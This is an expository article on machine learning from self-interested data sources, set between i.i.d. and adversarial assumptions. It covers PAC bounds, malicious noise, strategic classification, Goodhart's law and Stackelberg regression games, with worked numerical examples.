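# Learning from self-interested data sources: between independent sampling and adversarial data

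## The two standard assumptions about where data comes from

Machine learning fits a rule to examples and applies it to new cases. The examples come from patients, customers, companies, sensors and other programs, and learning theory has mostly relied on two assumptions about these sources. The first, independent sampling, is that the data comes from a random process that stays the same whatever the learner does. The second is that an adversary chooses or alters the data to make the learner fail. Research on learning from self-interested data sources studies the cases in between, where suppliers have their own aims, such as a cheaper insurance quote or an accepted application, and change their data when doing so benefits them. Most of the tools for modeling these cases come from work on the two older assumptions.

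### Independent sampling

In supervised learning, the learner receives examples that pair an input $x$ with a label $y$. The input might be a loan applicant's income and debts, and the label whether the applicant repaid. The learner picks a rule $h$ from a class $H$ of candidates, such as all rules that compare a weighted sum of the entries of $x$ with a cut-off. A loss function $\ell(h(x),y)$ measures the error of each prediction. The simplest, the 0–1 loss, is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.

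What matters to the learner is the expected risk, the average loss over the distribution $D$ of cases still to come:

$$R(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\ell(h(x),y).$$

The learner does not know $D$ and so cannot compute this. It can compute the empirical risk, the average loss on its $m$ training examples:

$$\hat R(h)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell(h(x_i),y_i).$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the rule with the lowest empirical risk, in the hope that its expected risk is also low. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) calls it the most important paradigm in the field.

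Independent sampling turns that hope into a guarantee. The assumption, which statisticians shorten to i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), is that every training example is a separate draw from $D$ and that future cases come from the same $D$. For one rule, fixed in advance, the training error then behaves like an opinion poll. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far it can stray:

$$P\big(|\hat R(h)-R(h)|\ge \xi\big)\le 2e^{-2m\xi^2}.$$

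With 1,000 examples, the chance of an error of five percentage points or more is below 1.4%.

ERM, however, chooses its rule after seeing the sample. It picks the one that looks best, and among many rules a few will look good by luck. The standard remedy is to add up the failure probabilities of all the candidates. Keeping one rule within five points with 95% confidence takes about 740 examples, and keeping a thousand rules within five points all at once, with the same confidence, takes about 2,120. The increase is only about threefold because the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rules.

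Most classes in use are infinite, since a weight can be any real number, so counting rules no longer helps. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, replaces the count. A class *shatters* a set of points if every possible labelling of those points is produced by some rule in the class. The VC dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, suppose each rule answers "yes" inside some interval of a line and "no" outside it. For any two points, there is an interval that contains both, neither, or either one alone. With three points, no interval contains the outer two and leaves out the middle one, so $d=2$. If a class can produce every labelling of a hundred points, some rule in it will fit those points perfectly whatever their labels are, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the rule will label new points correctly.

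Suppose some rule in the class makes no mistakes. A learner that finds a rule consistent with its sample then has, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a true error of at most $\varepsilon$, provided that

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\kappa}{\varepsilon}\Big(d\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big),$$

where $\kappa$ is a universal constant. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) sets this bound beside a lower limit for every learner, of order $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$, and *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025) presents a learner that attains the limit. If no rule in the class is perfect, the aim becomes to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best one, and the price goes up. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, give the classical figure as order $d/\varepsilon^2$. At $\varepsilon=0.05$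 that is a multiple of 400 times $d$ instead of 20 times $d$, give or take constants and logarithms. A class with infinite VC dimension is not learnable in this sense at all, *The optimal information complexity of VC learning* (2026) notes.

Leslie Valiant introduced this framework, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in 1984. The distribution $D$ can have any shape, and the learner need not know it, but $D$ must not change. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, compares the learner to an animal that has learned on the savannah which plants are good to eat, knowledge that may be worthless in a rain forest. The guarantee also fails if the choice of rule itself changes the distribution, because the sample then describes the population as it was before the learner chose.

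### Adversaries

The other tradition replaces all or part of the fixed distribution with an adversary, who can enter at three points.

It can wait until training is over and then alter the inputs. Security researchers call this evasion, and call the altered inputs adversarial examples. A spammer who rewords a message until the filter lets it through is doing just this. The usual defence is to choose the rule that does best after the worst alteration of size at most $r$:

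$$\min_{h\in H}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\ \ell(h(x'),y)\Big].$$

The adversary chooses the shift in the inner maximum, and the learner chooses the rule in the outer minimum. A linear rule classifies each input by the sign of the score $w\cdot x+b$. For such a rule, the inner problem has an exact solution, in which the worst shift of length $r$ changes the score by $r\|w\|$ in the harmful direction. An example is therefore classified correctly under every attack only if it lies on the correct side of the boundary by more than $r$. The training data can still be an unmanipulated sample from $D$. The adversary controls only the inputs at the moment of use, and the limit $r$ keeps those inputs informative.

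Alternatively, the opponent can corrupt the training set. Valiant proposed the best-known model of this, malicious noise, in 1985, and Kearns and Li worked out its limits in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993). Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) describe the procedure in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*. First, a clean sample is drawn from the distribution, and each example is marked independently with probability $\eta$. The adversary, who knows the learning algorithm, the distribution and the whole clean sample, then replaces the marked examples with anything it chooses.

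Call a rule deterministic if it always gives the same answer to the same input. Kearns and Li proved that, for all but trivial classes, no learner with a deterministic rule can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ once $\eta$ reaches

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

More data does not help, and neither does more computing power. Diochnos gives a short version of the proof, illustrated here with numbers. Let 90% of cases be of type $u$ and 10% of type $v$, and let two candidate rules agree on $u$ and disagree on $v$. The learner must achieve an error below 10%, so a deterministic rule must get $v$ right. The adversary controls one example in eleven and always submits $v$ with the wrong label. Honest examples of $v$ make up $\tfrac{10}{11}\times\tfrac{1}{10}=\tfrac{1}{11}$ of the data, and so do false ones. Whichever rule is true, $v$ appears with both labels equally often, so the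 learner can only guess which rule is true.

A learner that tosses a coin each time it meets $v$ is wrong on half of those cases, so its error is 5% instead of a possible 10%. In general, the best error that deterministic rules can guarantee is about $\eta/(1-\eta)$, and Blanc (2026) proved in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that randomised rules can halve it. Setting the halved error equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $\eta$ gives the threshold of $2\varepsilon/(1+2\varepsilon)$ in Servedio's survey. Even with randomised rules, the error still rises at least in proportion to the share of data that the adversary controls.

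Random label errors do less harm than malicious ones. If each label flips with probability $\eta$, whatever the example, a rule with true error $R$ disagrees with the noisy labels at the rate $\eta+(1-2\eta)R$. With a fifth of the labels wrong, a rule with 10% true error shows 26%, and one with 30% shows 38%. The better rule still has the lower observed error, so ERM works at any noise rate below one half if the sample is large enough. At a rate of 40%, the bound that Diochnos derives requires 25 times as many examples as with clean labels. A learner can therefore reach 90% accuracy with 40% random label errors, but malicious errors prevent this at a rate of about 9% if its rule is deterministic, and about 17% if the rule may randomise. Part of the gap arises because the malicious adversary can invent inputs as well as labels, and the rest because it chooses each corrupted example to do harm.

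The kind of harm the adversary can do depends on the learner's goals. Konstantinov and Lampert showed that the same adversary, given a different target, can in some situations leave the learner with a classifier that has the best possible accuracy but treats two groups of people very unequally.

The third opponent controls everything. In online learning there is no separate training set. In each round $t$ the learner commits to a rule $h_t$ (possibly at random), the adversary produces an example, the learner takes the loss, and the next round begins. A raw count of mistakes would be a poor yardstick, since the adversary can attach labels that nobody could predict. Theorists therefore compare the learner with the best single rule in hindsight. The difference is the regret, or external regret:

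$$\mathrm{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(h_t(x_t),y_t)-\min_{h\in H}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(h(x_t),y_t).$$

The learner succeeds if its regret per round shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. This is impossible for some very simple classes, such as the rules that cut a line at one point and answer "yes" to the right of the cut. These rules have VC dimension 1 and are among the easiest to learn from independent samples. But an adversary can always present the midpoint of the interval where the cut might still lie and label it by tossing a coin, so the learner is wrong half the time. After every round, some cut still fits all the labels so far, so the best rule in hindsight has made no mistakes and the regret is about $T/2$.

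### Adversaries of limited power

That example is contrived, since few real sources could place their data with such precision. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning*, remark that one can doubt the realism of both independent sampling and the worst case, and they offer a framework that treats the two as ends of one scale. In each round, the adversary must choose from a list of probability distributions, and the list may depend on what it has played before. The adversary is unrestricted if the list contains every distribution, and the result is independent sampling if the list contains a single distribution that is the same in every round.

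Several useful cases lie between independent sampling and fully adversarial data. A constrained adversary must obey a fixed condition, such as a limit on the total distance its examples move from round to round. A hybrid adversary picks the labels but must draw the inputs from a fixed distribution. A smoothed adversary chooses freely, and random noise then slightly changes its choice.

Rules that cut a line at a single point become learnable again under smoothing, which adds a little random noise to the adversary's examples. The stretch where the cut might lie halves every round, so after twenty rounds it is about a millionth of its original length. Noise only slightly larger than that will usually move the adversary's next example out of the stretch, to where the learner already knows the answer. Rakhlin and colleagues proved this for half-spaces, which extend these rules to any number of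 dimensions, and found that exponentially small noise is enough. They also found that the difficulty of supervised problems depends on how the inputs arise, however the adversary picks the labels. This is consistent with the example, where the coin-toss labels do harm only because the adversary can choose the inputs precisely.

These gains make worst-case theory far less pessimistic, but the scale measures only the opponent's power. At every point on it, the opponent still picks whichever available move raises the learner's regret the most. A customer seeking a discount doesn't fit on this scale, because she may be free to change much of her data but have no wish to raise the learner's error.

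### Describing what a source wants

*Trustworthy Machine Learning under Social and Adversarial Data Sources* (Shao, 2024) treats such customers as a separate kind of source. Its "social" sources include strategic individuals and self-interested data collectors, while its adversarial sources include attackers who poison training sets. Researchers use game theory to model the social sources.

A player's *utility* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the player prefers. A *best response* is the move that gives a player the highest utility, given the other player's move. A game is *zero-sum* if one player's gain always equals the other's loss, as when two people divide a fixed sum of money. In a *Stackelberg game*, one player (the leader) commits to a move, and the other (the follower) sees it and responds.

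In such a game, a teacher who announces what a test will cover is the leader, and the pupil is the follower. Suppose the pupil gains 10 units of utility from passing and loses 3 for each chapter she studies. If the test covers one chapter, her best response is to study it, for a utility of 7. If it covers two and she needs both to pass, her best response is to study both, for a utility of 4, because doing nothing would give her 0. A teacher who wants her to learn as much as possible should therefore announce the longer test.

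Now suppose studying each chapter lowers the pupil's utility by 6. Studying two chapters would lower it by 12 for a reward of 10, so her best response to the longer test is to study nothing. With the shorter test, she studies one chapter and gets 4 instead of 0, and the teacher gets one chapter learned instead of none. Both gain, which cannot happen in a zero-sum game. The right test depends on the pupil's utility, which the teacher has to know or guess. A pupil who only wanted to thwart the teacher would study nothing under either test, so a teacher who planned for that pupil would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

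In learning problems the learner usually leads, by committing to a rule $h$, and the source follows with data $a$. Write $L$ for the learner's loss and $U$ for the source's utility. The learner then solves

$$\min_{h}\ L\big(h,a^*(h)\big),\qquad a^*(h)\in\arg\max_{a}\,U(a,h).$$

If $U = L$, the source maximizes the learner's loss, and the problem becomes the min-max objective for evasion again. For any other $U$, the best rule may differ.

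## What separates a self-interested source from a malicious one

How far the best rule differs depends on what the source wants and on what it can do to get it, so a definition has to fix both. A source starts with true data $x$ and a true label $y$. It has a set $C(x)$ of feasible changes, meaning everything it could present to the learner, including $x$ itself. It also has a utility $u$, which ranks the results of presenting each of these to the rule $h$. A self-interested source presents

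$$x^*(h)\in\arg\max_{x'\in C(x)}\ u(x',x,y;h),$$

and if no change would raise its utility, it presents $x$. The learner's loss does not appear in the definition. The source may raise that loss, lower it or leave it where it was, but only as a by-product.

Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, writes the utility as a value minus a cost:

$$u(x',x;h)=\mathrm{val}(x';h)-\mathrm{cost}(x,x').$$

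For a loan applicant, the value might be 1 if the lender accepts and 0 otherwise, and the cost is the money and effort it takes to make $x$ look like $x'$.

*Adversaries with Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) treats both standard assumptions as special cases. The adversary is the source whose $u$ equals the learner's loss. If $u$ is zero everywhere, or if every change costs more than it could gain the source, the source never changes anything. The learner then receives the true data, so independent sampling holds if those data are independent draws from $D$.

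Formally, then, malice is one possible utility function. The difference between a self-interested source and a malicious one is clearest when the self-interested source already has what it wants. In the model of *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), an applicant whom the rule already accepts leaves her data alone. A malicious source controlling her application would make her look unqualified so that the rule wrongly rejects her.

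### A cutoff with three kinds of applicant

Suppose that applicants' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that applicants with a score of at least 0.5 are qualified. Each applicant can shift her reported score by up to 0.2, which does not change whether she is qualified. (The limit is the same if shifting costs 5 per unit of score and acceptance is worth 1, since a longer shift would cost more than acceptance is worth.) The learner accepts everyone whose reported score is at least a cutoff $t$.

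With honest scores, a cutoff of 0.5 makes no errors, and a learner who assumes independent sampling expects none in future. But if everyone wants acceptance, the applicants with true scores between 0.3 and 0.5, a fifth of the total and all unqualified, raise their scores to 0.5 and get in. With a cutoff of $t$, everyone with a true score of at least $t-0.2$ gets in, so the error rate is $|t-0.7|$ for cutoffs between 0.2 and 1. A cutoff of 0.7 makes no errors, because qualified applicants between 0.5 and 0.7 raise their scores to the cutoff and unqualified ones cannot reach it.

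If an adversary controls the shifts, it pushes unqualified applicants up and qualified ones down, and any rule, cutoff or not, then errs on at least 40% of applicants. The adversary can move both an unqualified score $x$ in $[0.1,0.5)$ and the qualified score $x+0.4$ to $x+0.2$, where any answer the rule gives is wrong for one of the two. These pairs cover 80% of applicants, so at least 40% get the wrong answer. Randomising doesn't help, because the two chances of error in each pair still add up to at least one.

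If the band within 0.2 of the cutoff contains 0.5, the adversary can put everyone in that band on the wrong side. Every cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 therefore has an error rate of exactly 40%, the lowest possible. The table also includes a population of people who would rather fail, as some might at a medical examination for conscription.

| Cutoff | Honest scores | Everyone wants acceptance | Everyone wants rejection | Adversary |
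|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 0% | 40% | 40% |

A learner that uses only the last column has no basis for choosing among these cutoffs. If applicants want to get in, that learner may have an error rate of 0% or 40%, depending on how it breaks the tie.

The example treats every shift as pretence. Podimata's survey separates features that cause the outcome from those that are only proxies for it, and an applicant who changes a causal feature changes her true label too. If the applicants between 0.3 and 0.5 studied until they really deserved 0.5, the cutoff of 0.5 would again make no errors, and a fifth of the applicants would be newly qualified. Their utility and their move would be the same as before, but the learner would now benefit. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026)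 argues that applicants can also be better off in the long run when the institution anticipates their responses.

### The argument against independent sampling

The guarantees for independent samples hold only while the distribution stays the same, and deploying a model can be enough to change it. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, gives the example of congestion on a network link. A model can predict congestion from past data, but once an operator uses the predictions to reroute traffic, the predictions are no longer true.

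If sources respond to the rule $h$, the data distribution $D(h)$ depends on that rule, and the learner's sample came from at most one of these distributions. A larger sample doesn't fix this. A million honest scores would only make the learner more certain of the cutoff at 0.5, which would still have a 20% error rate once sources respond to it.

Sources have the motive and the means to respond to a learning algorithm. Podimata mentions people who open extra credit accounts before applying for a loan, and students who retake the GRE admissions test or change schools for a better class rank. In the lecture course *Network Economics*, Loiseau (2016) adds users who obscure their personal data to protect their privacy. These users may not care what the learner predicts, but they too change the data in response to the algorithm.

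This step, about motive and means, is the most open to doubt. If few people know the rule, or if the prize isn't worth what it takes to change the data, $D(h)$ stays close to $D$ and the old guarantee nearly holds. Only field evidence can show how often this happens.

### Goodhart's law

Economists know this kind of failure as Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when policymakers rely on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularised a shorter version, which holds that a measure stops working well once people start aiming for it.

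Goodhart's law can hold even if no source reacts to anything. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the measure as $M=G+\xi$, where $G$ is the real goal and $\xi$ is the discrepancy. They study what happens to the cases with $M$ above a threshold $m$ as $m$ rises. Suppose that $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and normally distributed, and that $G$ has twice the variance of $\xi$. For a high threshold, the selected cases have an average $G$ of about two-thirds of $m$, so raising the threshold still raises the average $G$, although the correlation between $M$ and $G$ among these cases shrinks towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of the law. In the strong form, raising the threshold drives the average $G$ down to its minimum. In their example of the strong form, the discrepancy is often extreme and tends to be largest where $G$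 is smallest, so a very high $M$ mostly reflects a large discrepancy.

Their model excludes malicious players, and nobody in it alters data. Self-interested sources add another cause, because they deliberately increase $\xi$ whenever doing so benefits them. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025), a study of models that many parties train jointly, also connects Goodhart's law to strategic behaviour.

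Yet the popular version of Goodhart's law is too pessimistic about a learner who plans for the response. With the cutoff at 0.7, the score is a target for every applicant and still separates the qualified from the unqualified perfectly. Goodhart himself studied this problem with Hennessy. In *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), the learner's training data is clean, but future sources will alter their inputs at a known cost. They show that penalised regression, which shrinks the weights on the inputs to avoid fitting noise, is biased in this setting. When the cost depends on the absolute or percentage size of the change, they obtain predictions that manipulation does not affect. For each candidate rule, the learner alters the training data as sources would under that rule, and then measures the error. Applied to the honest scores in the example, this procedure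 gives the error rate $|t-0.7|$ and hence the right cutoff. But the learner must know the cost and what the sources want.

### The argument that worst-case defence costs too much

A learner that assumes every source is malicious does not need to know what each one wants. Bishop, Gerding and Tran-Thanh, in *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* (2020), accept that assumption for spam but think it too pessimistic for many other sources. One of their examples is a customer who fakes some details to get a cheaper insurance quote. They model this case as regression in which each data provider has a target prediction.

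Guarding against more changes can never lower the error a learner can guarantee, so the best attainable error with self-interested sources lies between the best attainable errors for clean and adversarial data. Many of the worst-case changes would not benefit the source. In the cutoff example, the adversary does half its damage at $t=0.5$ by making qualified applicants look worse, which no applicant who wants to get in would do. Ehrenberg and colleagues make the same observation about online sellers, who will try to make a product look better than it is but have no reason to make it look worse.

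Ehrenberg and colleagues measured how much accuracy a learner loses in image classification by guarding against such changes. They trained a standard neural network, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. With ordinary training, it classified 93.1% of unaltered pictures correctly. With adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to cause errors, it classified 79.8% correctly, a loss of 13.3 percentage points when nobody attacks. Against an adversary who gains from any error, the defended network scored 45.5%. The researchers also tested it against opponents who gain from only one wrong label per class, such as having a dog pass as a cat but not as a truck. Its accuracy against these opponents averaged 69.9% and ranged from 59.8% to 77.3%, depending on which labels they wanted. Guarding against labels that an opponent doesn't want also makes the network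 easier to fool into giving the ones the opponent does want.

The network with ordinary training scored 0.0% against the adversary. These figures support using a less demanding defence when the learner knows something about the opponent's aims, but they don't support going without one.

#### Is the worst case always safe?

Someone who favours worst-case defence can answer that its guarantee justifies the loss in accuracy. A rule that errs on at most 40% of cases against an adversary errs on at most 40% against anyone who can make the same changes, whatever they want, so the learner doesn't have to guess at motives. A cutoff of 0.7, chosen for people who want acceptance, errs on 40% of cases if they want rejection instead. Bishop and colleagues admit that their own method needs a verified sample that records what providers wanted, and that this information is often unavailable.

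The guarantee can be very weak. Suppose applicants can shift their scores by 0.25 instead of 0.2. Each unqualified score $x$ can be paired with the qualified score $x+0.5$. Both can reach $x+0.25$, so an adversary can make any rule err on at least half of the applicants. Accepting everyone without looking at their scores would do equally well, so a strict worst-case analysis gives the learner no reason to collect scores. But if the applicants want to get in, a cutoff of 0.75 makes no errors.

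The guarantee also covers only the changes that the learner anticipated. Work on image classifiers usually assumes that the attacker takes a given picture and alters it very slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined this assumption in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* and could not find a convincing real case in which an attacker would have to make an unnoticeable change. A vandal who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign, for instance, can knock it over. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that anyone should want a classifier that resists tiny alterations but reads ordinary signs less well. Asking what the attacker wants would have exposed the problem early, since someone who wants a crash has no reason to keep the alteration small.

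#### Can self-interest do as much harm as malice?

A self-interested source can act like a malicious one when its interests oppose the learner's. Admitting an unqualified applicant is an error for the learner, so her utility equals the learner's loss. The learner in the example was protected because qualified applicants also wanted to get in and shifted their scores too.

Suppose instead that qualified applicants report honestly, much as people who write ordinary email don't try to get past a spam filter. A cutoff of 0.7 now rejects the qualified applicants between 0.5 and 0.7, while a cutoff of 0.5 admits the unqualified ones between 0.3 and 0.5. Either way the error is 20%, and no rule can do better, even though nobody is malicious. At any reported score from 0.5 up to 0.7, an honest applicant looks the same as an unqualified one who has added 0.2. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made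 Practical* (2026) reports from its own experiments that models that resist strategic behaviour can wrongly reject some people. Researchers have yet to find an adequate remedy.

A source may profit from ruining a learner's accuracy. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes such an attack on SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam. The attacker sends messages containing a dictionary's worth of ordinary words. Once the filter has trained on them as spam, it starts to block legitimate mail, and the annoyed user switches it off and sees the attacker's advertisements. According to Loiseau's lectures, controlling 1% of the training messages is enough. Huang and colleagues add that a business could use the same method to stop a competitor from receiving orders by email.

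For a source like this, the worst-case model is close to the truth, and the objection holds. But the learner can still benefit from asking about motives, even when the two sides are in direct conflict. Loiseau presents a model by Chen and Leneutre in which an attacker with limited resources chooses among targets of different value, and a defender with limited resources chooses which of them to monitor. A rational attacker ignores targets below a certain value even if nobody watches them, so a defender who knows what the attacker values can save effort by leaving those targets unwatched.

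### Classifying sources

Security researchers classify attackers in several ways. Huang and colleagues classify them by whether they can influence the training data, what kind of damage they do and how specific their targets are. Gilmer and colleagues consider the attacker's goals, its knowledge, the inputs it can produce and who moves first. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of a system's life at which they attack.

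Most of these questions carry over to self-interested sources. The one about goals needs widening, because Gilmer and colleagues take an attacker to have succeeded when the system makes a labelling error, and many sources do not care whether it does. It also matters whether sources act alone, since a rule that can cope with individuals may fail against a group that coordinates. Here are the answers for four familiar sources:

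| | Spammers | Loan applicants | Artists who alter images | Paid reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they want | Advertisements in inboxes | A loan | No copying without payment | The fee |
| What they can change | Anything except the sales message | Some of the lender's data, at a cost | Their own pictures | Ratings and text |
| When they act | While the filter runs, sometimes in training | Before they apply | Before training | Before the ranking updates |
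| What they know | Which messages get through | Rough ideas about credit scoring | Little about any one model | That ratings count |
| Whether they act alone | One sender, many messages | Mostly | Effective in numbers | A seller hires many |

Spammers come closest to the adversary, but they do not fit the usual model, in which an adversary makes a small change to a given input. Gilmer and colleagues note that a spammer has no original message to stay close to and may write one from scratch, as long as it carries the advertisement. The set $C(x)$ is therefore huge, and a limit on the size of the change would describe it badly. Repetition helps the learner, because a spammer who has to commit to a method before the filter is trained gives it examples to train on.

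Loan applicants fit the cutoff example best, with some complications. Most models assume that people know the whole decision rule, which Podimata calls far from the truth. Applicants also differ in how hard it is for them to make a given change. Some changes, such as paying off a debt, make them better borrowers, so the lender should want to encourage those.

Artists who use Nightshade are harder to classify as self-interested or malicious. Nightshade, a free tool from researchers at the University of Chicago, alters pictures so that a model trained on them learns false associations. Scientific American reports that a few hundred treated images can be enough to make a generative model mistake a cat for a dog, and Ben Zhao, one of the tool's makers, says that hundreds of thousands of people have downloaded it. Judged by its effect on the training data, this is poisoning. But Zhao said on the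 university's podcast Big Brains that the tool gives "a little bit of teeth to copyright", and MediaNama (2024) quotes its makers as saying that their goal is not to break models. They want to raise the cost of training on unlicensed pictures until buying a licence becomes a real alternative.

If that is what artists want, the damage is a threat, and they have no reason to carry it out against a developer who pays. A worst-case analysis would miss this because it takes the poisoned pictures as given and covers only the choice of which rule to train. The developer can also buy a licence, which may benefit both sides. The order of moves also differs from the loan case, because the artist first publishes altered pictures and the developer then decides whether to copy them.

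Paid reviews involve two utilities, the reviewer's and the seller's. Suppose a seller pays a fee for every five-star review that stays online. The reviewer's utility is the fee minus the effort of writing. She has no stake in the accuracy of the ranking, and her rating does no harm if the product happens to be excellent. The seller is the one who wants the ranking to rise, and a hundred reviews he has bought are not a hundred independent opinions. The seller's utility is the useful one for predicting which products will attract false praise, but the reviewer's may matter more for stopping it, because a platform that quickly deletes suspicious reviews takes away her fee, even if the seller still wants a higher ranking.

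## Providers who want a particular prediction: regression from verified training data

A customer who fakes details to get a cheaper insurance quote often has a figure in mind, such as $100 less than her records justify. In regression, where the learner predicts a number instead of a class, one extra number per example, the prediction the source wants, is enough to describe such an aim.

### Stackelberg prediction games

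Models of this kind grew out of work on spam. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, pointed out that a fraudster's profit from stolen account details is not the reverse of an email provider's success at recognising spam, so a zero-sum model fits poorly. In their Stackelberg prediction game, the learner moves first by choosing a prediction rule with weights $w$. A single follower, representing all senders, honest and dishonest, then changes the data. Each player has its own loss function, and the follower is also penalised for the distance between the old data and the new. If several changes suit the follower equally well, the learner prepares for the one that would give the learner the greatest loss.

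The two researchers had earlier studied a version in which both players move at once. It assumes the senders know nothing about the filter, which is doubtful because a spammer can probe a filter with test messages.

In the Stackelberg version, the learner must solve a bilevel program, which is an optimisation problem that contains another one. Even linear bilevel programs are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Brückner and Scheffer simplified the task for senders with smooth, convex losses by replacing the inner problem with an equation for its solution. The simplified problem can still have several local minima, which are rules that no small change improves. Their solver could stop at any of these, even if a very different rule would be much better.

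The experiments used four collections of real email. Each method trained on 400 messages from the oldest 4,000 in a collection and then classified the later mail. In one version of the game, a sender's loss increases with the spam score the filter gives the message. That version did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 57 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. The corresponding counts were 48 and 9 against a version with worst-case senders, but only 16 and 14 against the model with simultaneous moves. On a collection that covered a few months, most methods did about equally well, probably because the mail had hardly changed.

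The senders in the fitted model also behaved sensibly. At one setting of the penalty for editing, they added about ten words to the average spam message and 0.3 words to the average legitimate one, although the penalty was the same for both. Honest senders have little reason to edit, because the filter's correct prediction is the one they want. The later mail in these tests came from real people, which makes it better evidence than a simulation, but those people were reacting to the filters they faced at the time, not to the ones in the experiment.

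### The model with verified data

Bishop and colleagues studied a narrower game that they could solve exactly. Each example is a triple $(x,y,z)$, where $x$ is a list of features, $y$ is the true label and $z$ is the prediction the data provider wants. A customer with medical costs of $5,000 who hopes for a quote based on $4,900 has $y=5000$ and $z=4900$.

The learner starts with $m$ triples that it knows to be genuine, perhaps because it paid to check a small sample. Data from before the rule came into use can serve the same purpose, as *Strategic Feature Selection* (2026) notes for a similar model in which organisations alter the records of the people they serve. The learner fits a linear rule $w$ to the genuine data and commits to it. Only then do providers, who can see $w$, replace $x$ with some $\hat x$. The training data is therefore clean, and the manipulation affects the later inputs.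 (Sources that misreport training data to move the rule itself need different methods.)

Changing $x$ to $\hat x$ costs the provider $\gamma\|x-\hat x\|^2$, where a larger $\gamma$ makes changes more expensive. The provider chooses

$$x^*=\arg\min_{\hat x}\ (w\cdot\hat x-z)^2+\gamma\|\hat x-x\|^2 .$$

The first term is the provider's disappointment with the prediction, and the second is the manipulation cost. The learner wants the $w$ that minimises the average of $(w\cdot x_i^*-y_i)^2$ over its examples.

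The provider's problem has an exact solution. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$(w\cdot\hat x-z)\,w+\gamma(\hat x-x)=0 .$$

The provider therefore moves $x$ only in the direction of $w$, since a move in any other direction would cost something without changing the prediction. Write $p=w\cdot\hat x$ for the manipulated prediction and $\alpha=\|w\|^2/\gamma$. Multiplying the equation by $w$ and dividing by $\gamma$ gives $p-w\cdot x=\alpha(z-p)$, and hence

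$$p=\frac{w\cdot x+\alpha z}{1+\alpha}.$$

The prediction after manipulation is a weighted average of the honest prediction, with weight 1, and the prediction the provider wants, with weight $\alpha$. The learner sets $\alpha$ through the size of $w$. If $w$ doubles, a provider needs only half the change in $x$ to shift the prediction by a given amount, and the penalty for changing $x$ falls to a quarter. A large $w$ therefore lets providers move the prediction most of the way to the one they want. Shrinking $w$ limits this shift but may make the rule fit the honest data badly.

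### Three data points

Suppose a single feature has the values 1, 2 and 3, the true label equals the feature, so $y=x$, and $\gamma=1$. Every provider wants a prediction one unit above the true label, so $z=y+1$.

Ordinary least squares minimises the squared error on the genuine data, which gives $w=1$ and a perfect fit to the three points. But with $w=1$ the weight on $z$ is also 1, so each prediction is halfway between $x$ and $x+1$. The providers report 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, and the mean squared error is 0.25.

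Now suppose the learner guards against the worst shift of up to 0.5 in each feature, which is how far these providers shift them. For a feature value $x$, the largest possible error is $|w-1|x+0.5|w|$. This is smallest at $w=1$ for all three points, so the cautious learner picks the same rule as the trusting one and again has an error of 0.25.

A learner that models the providers' aim picks a $w$ of about 0.75. The weight on $z$ falls to 0.5625, and the predictions after manipulation are 1.20, 2.04 and 2.88. The mean squared error is about 0.019, less than a tenth of the other two learners' error. The rule predicts too little on honest inputs, and the providers' exaggeration raises the predictions to roughly the right level. If the providers are honest, the predictions are 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25, and the error is about 0.29.

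The example also has a second local minimum, near $w=-3$, where solvers that look only at nearby rules can get stuck. The weight on $z$ there is 9, so the honest predictions, though absurd, count for only a tenth of the result, and the error after manipulation is about 0.117. This is six times the best error, but any small change to the rule increases it. A search that always moves downhill reaches $w=0.75$ if it starts at $w=0$, but ends near $w=-3$ if it starts at $w=-1$.

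### When manipulation helps the learner

Some providers want an accurate prediction, so $z=y$. Manipulation then divides the error they would get from honest reporting by $1+\alpha$, so it can only reduce the error.

For instance, if the labels in the example are changed to 1, 2 and 4, no rule of the form $wx$ fits them exactly. Least squares gives a $w$ of about 1.21, with a mean squared error of 0.119 on honest data. Once the providers adjust their features to get the right answer, the error falls to 0.019.

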